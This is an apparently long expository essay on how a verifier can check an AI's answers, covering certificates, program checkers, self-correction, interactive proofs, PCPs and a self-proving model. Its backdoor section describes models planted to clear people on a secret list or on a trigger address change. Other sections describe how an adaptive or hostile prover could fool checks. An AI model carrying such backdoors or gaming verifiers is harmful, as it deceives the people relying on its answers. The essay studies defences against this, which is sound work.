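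Duality gives a weaker guarantee for problems that need whole-number choices, such as planning a route past 40 addresses. It still gives a lower bound on the route's length, but the shortest route may be longer than that bound. The business owner can compute one simple lower bound without the AI. Every round trip enters and leaves each stop, so its length is at least half the sum, over all stops, of the distances to each stop's two nearest neighbours. If this shows that every route is at least 115 kilometres, a 120-kilometre route is at most 4.4% longer than the shortest, which may be good enough for the owner.

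### Programs that justify their answers

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm "certifying" if it produces a certificate with every answer. Given an input *x*, it returns an output *y* and a certificate *w*. A separate checker takes all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

The idea became a design principle after a bug in LEDA, a software library whose developers included Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. In 1991, LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug, which was in the program's implementation of a well-known and correct algorithm.

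The program already supplied evidence when it answered "planar", but users had to trust it when it answered "non-planar". The new program supports that answer by pointing out one of two small patterns in the network. Kuratowski proved in a 1930 paper that every non-planar network contains at least one of them, possibly with extra points along its lines. One pattern is five points that are all joined to each other. The other is two groups of three points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other.

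The user only needs to know why such a pattern can't be drawn flat, and the proof for the five points is short. In a flat drawing of a connected network, the number of points plus the number of areas equals the number of lines plus two, counting the outside as an area. Joining every pair of the five points takes ten lines, so a flat drawing would have seven areas. But each area needs at least three lines around it, and each line borders at most two areas, so ten lines allow at most six areas. The user doesn't have to understand the harder half of the theorem, which is that every non-planar network contains one of the patterns.

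McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. These are some of the simpler certificates:

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18 | The numbers 4 and −5 | 18 divides both numbers, and 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so every common divisor also divides 18 |
| These are the shortest distances from the depot to every junction | The last road on the way to each junction | No road offers a shorter way, and each distance equals the previous junction's distance plus the road's length |
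| These 12 players, some of whom refuse to play each other, can form at most five pairs | A label of 0, 1 or 2 for each player | Every willing pair includes a 1 or consists of two 2s. With four 1s and three 2s, there can be at most 4 + 1 pairs |

Producing a certificate can slow the program down. McConnell and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of two to ten for planarity, while it is negligible for the matching problem in the last row.

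### What the verifier still has to trust

The program that finds the answer can be arbitrarily complicated. Mehlhorn points out in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that it can even stay secret, provided that the checker is public. This suits AI models, whose inner workings users can't inspect. The verifier has to trust only the checker and the acceptance condition.

A checker can seem correct and still accept wrong answers. The test for shortest distances in the table is sound only if every road has a length greater than zero. Suppose the only road from the depot is one kilometre long and leads to a junction, and a road of length zero connects that junction to a second one at the same location. An AI could claim that both junctions are zero kilometres from the depot and use each distance to justify the other, and every check would pass. McConnell and colleagues fix this by also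 numbering the junctions, so that they can't justify each other in a circle.

Certificates can also depend on an unchecked assumption. To prove that a name is missing from an alphabetical register, an AI can point to two neighbouring entries that the name would fall between. This proves nothing if the register is out of order, and the check would no longer be quick if we had to read the whole register to confirm its order.

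Even the most careful checking of the Pythagorean proof establishes the theorem only if the formula correctly expresses the original question. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result, using a checker that came with its own computer-checked proof of correctness. The check took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as solving the problem again. For the original proof, Heule produced the formula with a 19-line program, which a person can check by reading.

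### When to stop looking for a certificate

A claim that something exists has a short certificate if the thing is small and quick to test. A claim that something doesn't exist is less likely to have one, especially if deciding whether the thing exists is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP). This is the case for three-colourings, satisfying assignments and routes below a given length.

Exact counts are usually harder to certify. An AI can prove that at least 1,000 guest lists obey the rules by sending 1,000 of them, but to prove that there are exactly 1,000, it must also rule out all the others. It is also hard to certify that a chess player can force a win, because the evidence must include an answer to every possible reply by the opponent. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of ten turns, the evidence must cover about 6 × 10¹⁴ lines of play.

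Asking for a short certificate is still worthwhile, because these limits apply to whole families of problems and a particular case may have a short proof. The verifier can set a maximum length for the certificate and a time limit for checking it. If the AI can't meet them, the verifier might accept a weaker claim, such as a route within 5% of the shortest, or accept a long proof that a computer can check. Otherwise, the verifier can next try asking the AI questions that it can't predict. Enough rounds of such questions, in what is called an interactive proof, can convince the verifier even that a formula has no satisfying assignment, with only a small chance of error.

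## Program checkers and self-correction

A verifier without a certificate can sometimes test an answer by using random numbers or by running the program that produced it on further inputs. Blum and Kannan (1995) call such a procedure a program checker in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Rice's theorem rules out a universal bug detector, so they check one answer at a time instead.

Let *f* be the function the user wants to compute, *P* the untrusted program and *x* the user's input. A checker for *f* is a fast randomised procedure that can run *P* on any inputs and then accepts or rejects *P*'s answer on *x*. It must meet two conditions:

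- If *P* is right on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If *P*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), the checker rejects with high probability.

The definition gives no guarantee for a program *P* that is right on *x* but wrong on another input, so the checker may reject its correct answer on *x*. A rejection shows that *P* has a fault, but the fault need not affect the user's question. This matters for AI systems because nearly all of them are wrong on some inputs.

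A procedure could meet both conditions by ignoring *P* and computing *f*(*x*) itself. Blum and Kannan rule this out with the "little-oh" property. As inputs grow, the checker's running time, not counting the time *P* spends answering, must shrink toward zero as a fraction of the time needed to compute *f*. Ergun, Kannan and Kumar point out in *Spot-Checkers* that a checker faster than every correct program for *f* must also differ from all of them. A programmer therefore can't use a second copy of the same code, with the same bug, as a checker.

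### Freivalds' test for matrix products

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B* by the schoolbook method, we pair each row of *A* with each column of *B*, multiply their matching entries, and add up the results. The product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices has 10⁸ entries, and each takes 10,000 multiplications, for a total of 10¹².

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check a matrix product. Suppose an AI claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The verifier picks a random column *r* of 10,000 entries, each 0 or 1, and computes *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. If the claim is true, *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes 10⁸ multiplications, so the three products in one round take about 3 × 10⁸.

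In a 2 × 2 example, *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI's answer *C* has 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects. The column (1, 1) also exposes the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it.

A wrong product of any size fails the check at least half the time. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*. If the other entries of *r* stay fixed, changing the *j*th from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, in the row with the wrong entry, by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero both before and after, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. The probability that twenty independent rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

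Those twenty rounds take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook product. The difference is smaller for faster multiplication algorithms. Strassen's algorithm, from 1969, needs about 1.7 × 10¹¹ multiplications at this size, or 28 times as many as the check. The verifier can also speed up the check by drawing the entries of *r* from 0 to 999. Each round then misses an error at most one time in 1,000, so two rounds reduce the chance of missing it to at most one in a million.

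The verifier must keep *r* secret until the AI has committed to *C*. An AI that knew *r* would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of *C*. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest that checkers in real-time systems generate their random bits in advance and store them. This saves time and still catches ordinary bugs, but to be safe against a hostile program, the checker must keep the program from reading the stored bits. They also want to adapt checkers to computers that work with real numbers, where rounding means that even a correctly computed product may not match exactly. The verifier then has to allow a small difference, and a hostile AI can hide errors smaller than that.

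### Questioning a program about shuffled networks

Unlike Freivalds' test, which needs only the program's original product, Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism relies on asking the program further questions. Two networks are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. If six people each shake hands with two others, the handshakes could form one ring of six or two rings of three, and no renaming turns one pattern into the other. The difference is obvious here, but when Blum and Kannan devised their checker, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for deciding whether two large networks are isomorphic.

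If the program answers that two networks match, the verifier can use the program to find the renaming. The verifier attaches a distinctive tail of extra points to one point in the first network, then tries the same tail on each point of the second until the program answers that the marked networks match. The verifier leaves both tails in place and repeats this with a different tail for the next point. Once every point is paired, the verifier uses the complete renaming to compare the two networks line by line. The verifier rejects the answer if no point in the second network gives a match at some step, or if the renaming fails.

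If the program answers that the networks differ, there is no renaming to check, so the verifier flips a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. A correct program answers yes if the copy came from the first network and no if it came from the second. But if the original answer was wrong and the two networks do match, the program can't tell which network was copied, so it gives the expected answer only half the time. Its chance of passing twenty rounds is again below one in a million.

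### Which problems have checkers

Blum and Kannan also proved that a yes-or-no problem has a checker exactly when both its "yes" and its "no" answers have a certain kind of interactive proof, as *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains. In these proofs, the prover is a fixed function that needs no ability beyond solving the problem itself. This limit is necessary because the verifier can query only the program, and even a perfect program couldn't supply answers to harder problems.

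Some very hard problems pass this test. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. The blog post lists all complete problems for PSPACE and EXP as checkable. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP is the class it can solve in exponential time. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) adds complete problems for P^#P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time with an oracle that counts solutions.

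Chess extended to boards of every size has a checker, because deciding who can force a win is then EXP-complete, and every EXP-complete problem has one. The checker could confirm the answers of a program that judged every position on every board correctly. It doesn't help much with a program built only for the ordinary board, because it would also have to run that program on positions from larger boards.

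Only problems in both NEXP and coNEXP can have checkers. For these problems, "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs of at most exponential length that a computer can verify in time exponential in the size of the question. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) describes a problem that doesn't seem to have a checker, which is 3-SAT for formulas so large that the input has to be a small circuit that generates the formula. This problem is NEXP-complete, so a checker for it would make NEXP and coNEXP equal.

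It is unclear whether ordinary SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, has a program checker. The verifier can check a "yes" by extracting a satisfying assignment, as the dinner host did. For a "no", the known interactive proofs need a prover that can count satisfying assignments, or at least find the remainder when the count is divided by some fixed number. A program that only solves SAT may not be able to do that. The blog post called the question open in 2004, Mahmoody and Xiao were still working on it in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (2010), and nobody seems to have settled it since. In practice, a verifier can have a SAT solver produce a proof log instead.

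A verifier can check answers to more problems if it has several programs and at least one is always right, even if it doesn't know which. If they all give the same answer, it must be correct. If they disagree, the verifier needs a procedure for finding the program that is always right, which *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* calls a selector. The paper constructs selectors for the complete problems of EXP^NP, a class that contains NEXP. These problems can't have checkers unless EXP^NP equals NEXP. The method depends on at least one program always being right, but two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

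### Repairing a program that is usually right

A checker can only reject a wrong answer, but for some functions the verifier can also recover the right one. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how in a paper that Warmbrand (2003) summarises in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. They pair a self-tester with a self-corrector. The self-tester estimates whether a program is right on most inputs. If it is, the self-corrector can use the program to get the right value on any input.

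The simplest case is a linear function, one for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Suppose the task is to multiply a number by 37 and take the remainder after dividing by 101. The inputs are the numbers from 0 to 100, and sums and differences also wrap around at 101. To test the program, the verifier picks random *x* and *y* and checks that

*P*(*x* + *y*) = *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*).

For *x* = 20 and *y* = 50, the correct values are 33 and 32, which add up to 65, the correct value for 70, so a correct program passes. If a program fails on a fraction δ of all pairs, and δ is below 2/9, then it agrees with some linear function on at least 1 − 2δ of the inputs. If δ were 5% or more, the chance of 200 random pairs all passing would be below 1 in 28,000. So if all 200 pass, the verifier can be confident that the program agrees with a linear function on at least 90% of inputs.

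It might be the wrong linear function, though. A program that multiplies by 38 passes every test. Every linear function on these inputs multiplies by a constant, so the verifier only needs to find the function's value at 1 and compare it with 37. The program might be wrong at 1, so the verifier has to get that value by self-correction.

Self-correction works as follows. To find *f*(*x*), the verifier picks a random *r* and computes

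*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

If both answers are right, the result is *f*(*x*), because *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). For *x* = 20 and *r* = 50, the result is 65 − 32 = 33. Whatever *x* is, *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The verifier has therefore replaced *x*, which the program may get wrong, with two random inputs.

Suppose the program is wrong on one input in ten, including *x*. Asking for *P*(*x*) repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. But each of the two random inputs has only a 10% chance of being one the program gets wrong, so the difference is right at least 80% of the time. The verifier repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With 11 repetitions, that result is wrong at most 1.2% of the time. With 51, which takes 102 questions, the chance of error falls below one in a million. The method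 works as long as the program is wrong on fewer than one input in four, because each repetition is then wrong less than half the time.

### Lipton's method for the permanent

In the late 1980s, Richard Lipton applied the same idea to a much harder function, the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two from the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. This counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

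The permanent is a nonlinear polynomial in the matrix entries. To find the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix *A*, the verifier picks a random matrix *R* and runs the program to get the permanents of *A* + *R*, *A* + 2*R* and so on up to *A* + (*n* + 1)*R*. The permanent of *A* + *tR* is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *n*, so *n* + 1 values determine it. The verifier uses them to calculate its value at *t* = 0, which is the permanent of *A*.

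In the 2 × 2 example, suppose *R* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The program should return 33, 70 and 121 for *t* = 1, 2 and 3. A polynomial of degree 2 satisfies

value at 0 = 3 × (value at 1) − 3 × (value at 2) + (value at 3),

which gives 99 − 210 + 121 = 10, as it should. In a real application, the verifier would do all the arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime larger than the permanent could be. This makes each of the matrices sent to the program completely random when looked at alone, so none of them reveals anything about *A*.

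All *n* + 1 answers have to be right, so this method tolerates fewer errors than the one for linear functions. If the program is wrong on at most one matrix in 3*n*, each attempt succeeds about two-thirds of the time, and the verifier can again take the most common result. For 30 workers, each attempt takes 31 questions, and the program may be wrong on at most one matrix in 90. Later methods use ideas from error-correcting codes and tolerate a program that is wrong on almost half of all matrices. Either way, the program has to handle random matrices full of very large numbers, and good results on tables of workers and jobs wouldn't show that it can.

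### Why the program must not adapt

These self-correction methods assume that *P* is a fixed program, so its answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A program with a memory could answer correctly during the linearity test and then add 1 to every second answer. The verifier would compute *P*(*x* + *r*) − (*P*(*r*) + 1), which is always one less than *f*(*x*), and all 51 votes would agree on the wrong value. Asking the two questions in random order would expose this trick. But a program that remembered *x* could use the difference between the two questions to identify which was which, and adjust its answers accordingly.

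A language model is adaptive in this sense within a single conversation, because each reply depends on everything before it. The verifier can ask each question in a separate conversation, with no shared memory and in random order. This should be enough for an honest but error-prone model. It gives less protection against a hostile company that runs the model and could log the questions and link them.

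The graph-isomorphism checker doesn't need this assumption, because remembering earlier questions doesn't help the program predict the next coin flip. Checkers for EXP-complete problems need it unless PSPACE equals EXP. Single-prover interactive proofs allow for a prover that adapts, but they exist only for problems in PSPACE.

### Removing hidden faults from trained models

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction against backdoors, which are faults deliberately hidden in a machine-learning model. In its example, a tax authority buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The model is right on 90% of randomly chosen returns, but the seller has arranged for it to clear everyone on a secret list. Alternatively, it clears any return whose address contains a particular small change, such as "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street", and the seller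 charges tax evaders to learn which change they need.

Finding a program's faults may be infeasible. In 2022, Goldwasser and three other researchers showed that a seller can plant some backdoors in a model that nobody can detect without breaking standard encryption. Self-correction doesn't require finding the inputs on which a program is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

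Their simplest method is for tasks in which the right answer is close to a linear function of *n* numbers. The formula *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*) relied on sums that wrap around, but sums of real measurements don't. If *x* is an unusually large house, adding or subtracting a random house may give something unlike any house the model was trained on, so its prediction there isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line with *x*, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible inputs. The model is therefore very likely to be right at both points, and the verifier extends the line through the two predictions to estimate the value at *x*. The verifier repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few corrupted predictions don't matter.

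This takes no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with *n*, whereas fitting a new linear model from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to *n*. But small errors grow when the verifier extends the line. To guarantee an answer within δ, both the model and the linear function that the task is supposed to follow must be within δ/(20*n*) of the true answer on nearly all inputs. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 measurements. For a corrected price within $10,000, the model would have to be within $5 on nearly all houses, and a linear formula would have to match actual prices as closely. An attacker can still choose where in the $10,000 margin the answer falls. A second version of the method removes any consistent bias by comparing the model with some labelled examples, provided that the noise in the true answers is harmless.

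For polynomials of degree *d*, the method uses *d* + 1 points on the line, much as Lipton's does, and can multiply errors by about (*nd*²)^*d*, where *n* is the number of measurements. For 100 measurements and degree 3, the factor is roughly 700 million.

Another method works for some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, including those that a shallow decision tree can compute by checking a few inputs in turn. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same combinations, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

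All these guarantees require a model that is accurate on average, which the buyer can easily test on random examples. They also require the task to have the right mathematical form, with inputs spread evenly over a known range, and the buyer usually has to assume this. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. For tasks with no structure, questioning the suspect model takes at least as much work as collecting labelled examples and training a new one. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

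### Which AI tasks have the right structure

Self-correction suits tasks in which algebra lets the verifier rewrite one input as several random ones and then combine the answers. Arithmetic with remainders, the evaluation of polynomials and some functions used in cryptography all allow this. So does matrix multiplication, since for random matrices *R* and *S*,

*AB* = (*A* − *R*)(*B* − *S*) + (*A* − *R*)*S* + *R*(*B* − *S*) + *RS*.

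With remainders modulo a prime, each of the four products on the right involves two completely random matrices.

SAT probably doesn't allow self-correction. According to *Is Satisfiability Checkable?*, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that if SAT had a self-corrector that chose all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy (a series of complexity classes built on top of NP) would collapse. Most theorists believe it doesn't collapse.

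Open-ended text has no such structure. Suppose a landlord asks an AI to draft a lease. Nobody knows how to replace that request with requests for several random documents whose correct drafts could be combined into the right lease. A lease also has no single correct wording for a majority vote to settle on. The model can reread and fix its draft, but this self-revision has no comparable guarantee. Comparing answers to related questions, as some people do with forecasts, can expose a contradiction but doesn't show which answer is wrong.

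The landlord could word the request in ten ways and see what most of the drafts have in common. This resembles randomised smoothing, a defence that queries a model at many points close to the input and combines the results. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this defence fails against a backdoor because an attacker who cares about one input can corrupt everything near it without noticeably changing the model's average accuracy. All ten requests would still concern the same flat and landlord, so if the model has learned to leave out a tenant's right to a deposit refund whenever this landlord's name appears, all ten leases will leave it out.

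## Interactive proofs with a single prover

There is no known short certificate that an AI could always send to prove that two large networks differ in structure. It can still convince a verifier by passing the coin-flip test from Blum and Kannan's checker. In each of twenty rounds, the verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two networks and shuffles its labels, and the AI must identify which network the shuffled copy came from.

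This is an interactive proof, an exchange in which the verifier asks random questions and accepts a false claim only with small probability. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest prover here, because if the networks match, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin flip.

Unlike a certificate, a transcript of the exchange can't convince anyone else. It shows twenty shuffled networks and twenty right answers, but the verifier could have written it alone, since it had the result of every coin flip. Anyone else who wants to be convinced has to ask the prover their own questions.

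### Checking a total without adding it up

The coin-flip test suits only a few problems. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, is much more general. It checks the total of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Thaler, in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, uses the example

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 2*x*₁³ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃.

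The eight settings give the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12. With three variables the verifier would just add them itself, but the same method works for forty variables, where the sum has a trillion terms. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, in this case 101.

1. The AI claims that the total is 12 and sends the polynomial 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1. This should be the sum of *g* over all settings of *x*₂ and *x*₃, with *x*₁ left open as *X*. Its values at 0 and 1 should therefore add up to the total, and they do, since 1 + 11 = 12.
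2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 2, and announces it. The polynomial equals 69 there. The AI now has to show that *g*, with *x*₁ = 2, adds up to 69 over the four settings of *x*₂ and *x*₃.
3. The AI sends 34 + *X*, with *x*₂ left open. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69 and picks another random number, 3, where the polynomial equals 37.
4. The AI sends 16 + 5*X*, with *x*₃ left open. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37 and picks 6, where the polynomial equals 46.
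5. No variables are left, so the verifier calculates *g*(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 without help, and accepts.

Now suppose the AI claims that the total is 13. It can't send the true first polynomial, whose values add up to 12, so it has to send a false one. After the verifier picks a random number, the AI is left with a new false claim to defend, and the same thing happens in every round:

| Round | False total to defend | False message | Random number | Value of the message | True value |
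|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8*X*³ + 3*X* + 1 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 2 | 71 | 34 + 3*X* | 3 | 43 | 37 |
| 3 | 43 | 16 + 11*X* | 6 | 82 | 46 |

At the end the verifier calculates *g*(2, 3, 6), gets 46 instead of 82, and rejects.

The AI avoids detection only if a random number is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one, after which it can answer honestly. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, and the verifier rejects any polynomial whose degree is too high. The degrees here are 3, 1 and 1, so the AI avoids detection with probability at most 3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101, or about 5%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, the bound is about 2 in 10¹⁸.

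The verifier announces each random number, unlike the result of the coin flip, which it had to hide, but only after the AI has sent its polynomial for that round. If the AI knew in advance that the first number would be 2, it could send a false polynomial that equals 69 at 2.

For a polynomial with 40 variables and degree 3 in each, the verifier reads 40 short messages and evaluates the polynomial once. Computing the sum directly would take 1.1 trillion evaluations, and the honest prover needs about four times as many, or 4.4 trillion.

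### Interactive proofs for "no"

We can turn logical formulas into sums of this kind. In the dinner example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if Ann, Ben and Cat come and 0 if they don't. The rule that Ann and Cat can't both come becomes 1 − *ac*, which is 1 if the guest list satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The rule that Ann or Ben must come becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. Multiplying the expressions for all five rules gives a polynomial that is 1 for a valid list and 0 for any other. Its total over the eight lists is the number of valid ones, so the claim that no list works is equivalent to the claim that the total is 0.

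The AI can prove that a formula has no satisfying assignments, or exactly 1,000 of them, though neither claim has a known short certificate in general. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which must be larger than the number of possible assignments because otherwise a total equal to the prime would reduce to 0.

Soon after Lund and his colleagues found the protocol, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One such problem is whether a player can force a win within a given number of moves in a game like chess. Interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with that much memory can work through every possible conversation, one at a time, and find the prover's best strategy. So IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs with polynomial-time verifiers, is equal to PSPACE.

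The theorem is much less useful in practice than it sounds because it places no limit on the honest prover's work. For 100 guests, computing the AI's messages means summing about 10³⁰ terms, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion terms per second. A good solver might find in a minute that no guest list works and still be unable to produce those messages.

A cleverer way of adding won't help with every sum of this kind. VP ≠ VNP, the subject of the "dual proofs" that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* listed in December 2026, implies that some of these sums can't be calculated with only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) note in *Delegating Computation* that the early protocols needed more than polynomial time from the honest prover even when theorists scaled them down to problems that a computer can solve quickly.

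### Protocols an honest prover can afford

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum first published a doubly efficient protocol in 2008. In such a protocol, the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. The verifier could in principle solve the problems this protocol handles alone, but the protocol saves it time.

The computation is represented as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each gate combines two values from the layer below. A circuit's depth is its number of layers, which determines how long the computation would take with unlimited processors running in parallel. Adding a million numbers takes about a million gates but only 20 layers, because each layer adds the values in pairs and so halves how many remain.

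The protocol starts at the output and works down to the input. The AI's claim about each layer can be written as a sum over the values in the layer below. The sum-check protocol reduces that claim to one about the value of a polynomial, which encodes the lower layer, at a single random point. The final claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check the claim itself. If the output is wrong, the AI is left with a false claim at every layer unless it gets lucky with a random number, as with the false total of 13.

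For an input of length *n* and a circuit with *S* gates and depth *d*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove these costs:

- The honest prover's time is polynomial in *S*.
- The verifier's time is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *d* and log *S*.
- The length of the conversation is *d* multiplied by a polynomial in log *S*.

The verifier saves a lot of work when the circuit is shallow, but little when the computation is a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, because the circuit is then nearly as deep as it is large. The circuit also needs a regular structure with a short description, since the verifier doesn't have time to read all of it. For an irregular circuit, the verifier has to do some slower preparation first.

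*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) surveys this protocol and a later one by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum. The later protocol handles deep computations that run in polynomial time and use less memory than about the square root of the input length. Goldreich also shows that no doubly efficient proof exists for a problem that needs much more memory than it takes to store the input.

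One of Goldreich's simpler examples gives a practical way to prove a "no". If five people in a group of 1,000 all know one another, the AI can prove it by naming them, and the verifier checks the ten pairs. To prove that no such five exist, the AI proves that a sum equals 0. The sum has one term for each ordered choice of five people, about 10¹⁵ terms, and a term is 1 if the five all know one another and 0 otherwise. Computing the AI's messages takes a lot of computation but is feasible for a data centre. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the length of the list of who knows whom. With the people numbered in binary, the protocol takes 50 rounds, and working modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 keeps the chance of error below 1 in 10¹⁶.

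A trusted computer should do the verifier's arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues study conversations in which a fallible person does the checks, and they point out that every extra check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, and rejects whenever a check seems to fail, would reject an honest AI in about 40% of 50-round conversations.

### Evidence the verifier barely reads

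Spot checks worked badly on the map of sixty regions because a hostile prover could leave just one bad border. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, prevents this by encoding the evidence in a longer form, in which any attempt to support a false claim produces errors in many places. Polynomials are useful here too, because two different low-degree polynomials must differ at nearly every point.

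The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that every claim with a short certificate also has a PCP of polynomial length. The verifier reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the PCP is, and catches a false claim at least half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a million.

As Goldwasser and colleagues explain, this works only if the verifier holds the whole PCP or has some guarantee that the prover can't change it once the reading starts. Receiving the whole PCP would take too long. But if the verifier just asks an AI what bit 5,012 is, the AI can make up whatever answer fits the question.

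In 1992, Joe Kilian solved this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Different texts can share a fingerprint, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two that do. The AI splits the PCP into blocks and fingerprints each one, then fingerprints pairs of fingerprints, and repeats this until one is left. It sends this final fingerprint to the verifier before seeing any questions. A PCP with a billion blocks needs about 30 levels of fingerprints, so to reveal a block, the AI sends it with the 30 or so fingerprints that the verifier needs to recalculate the final one. If the result doesn't match the fingerprint sent at the start, the verifier rejects.

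Micali then removed the interaction by using the hash function to choose the questions. The AI runs both sides of the exchange alone and produces a short string that anyone can check, unlike the transcript of an exchange that relied on a verifier's coin flips. Cryptographers call this string a succinct non-interactive argument, and the most common kind is the SNARK. Chen and colleagues note that such arguments are already in wide use. Many newer ones avoid the original PCPs, and Thaler writes in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that the SNARKs with the fastest known prover rely on sum-check.

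An argument gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof, because it is sound only against provers with bounded computing power, while an interactive proof is sound against every prover, whatever its computing power. With an argument, convincing evidence for false claims may exist, and the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find it. In Kilian's system, for example, a prover that found two blocks with the same fingerprint could commit to one and later reveal the other.

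That reliance always involves an unproved assumption. Goldreich shows that if any argument system is sound only against computationally limited provers, then some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved. In return for the assumption, arguments cover every polynomial-time computation, including deep computations that use a lot of memory, which doubly efficient proofs can't handle. The trade is good if the prover is an ordinary company, but riskier if it is an AI that might discover a weakness in the hash function before anyone else.

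A verifier can check even more if it has two provers that can't communicate. It can then check any claim in NEXP by checking that the provers' answers are consistent with each other.

### Training a model to prove its answers

To be an honest prover, a language model has to produce the right messages as well as the right answer. Amit and colleagues call a model that does both "self-proving". They trained a small one (6.3 million parameters) to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. With each answer, it had to send the two multipliers that certify it. For 252 and 198, these are 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, the greatest common divisor.

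| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not trained to prove |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for each proof the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with the intermediate steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the second row was nearly always right, but a user who required proof would have rejected more than a third of its correct answers. Models trained to write out the steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the multipliers, nearly closed this gap. They also proved some answers that needed more steps than their training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the written steps.

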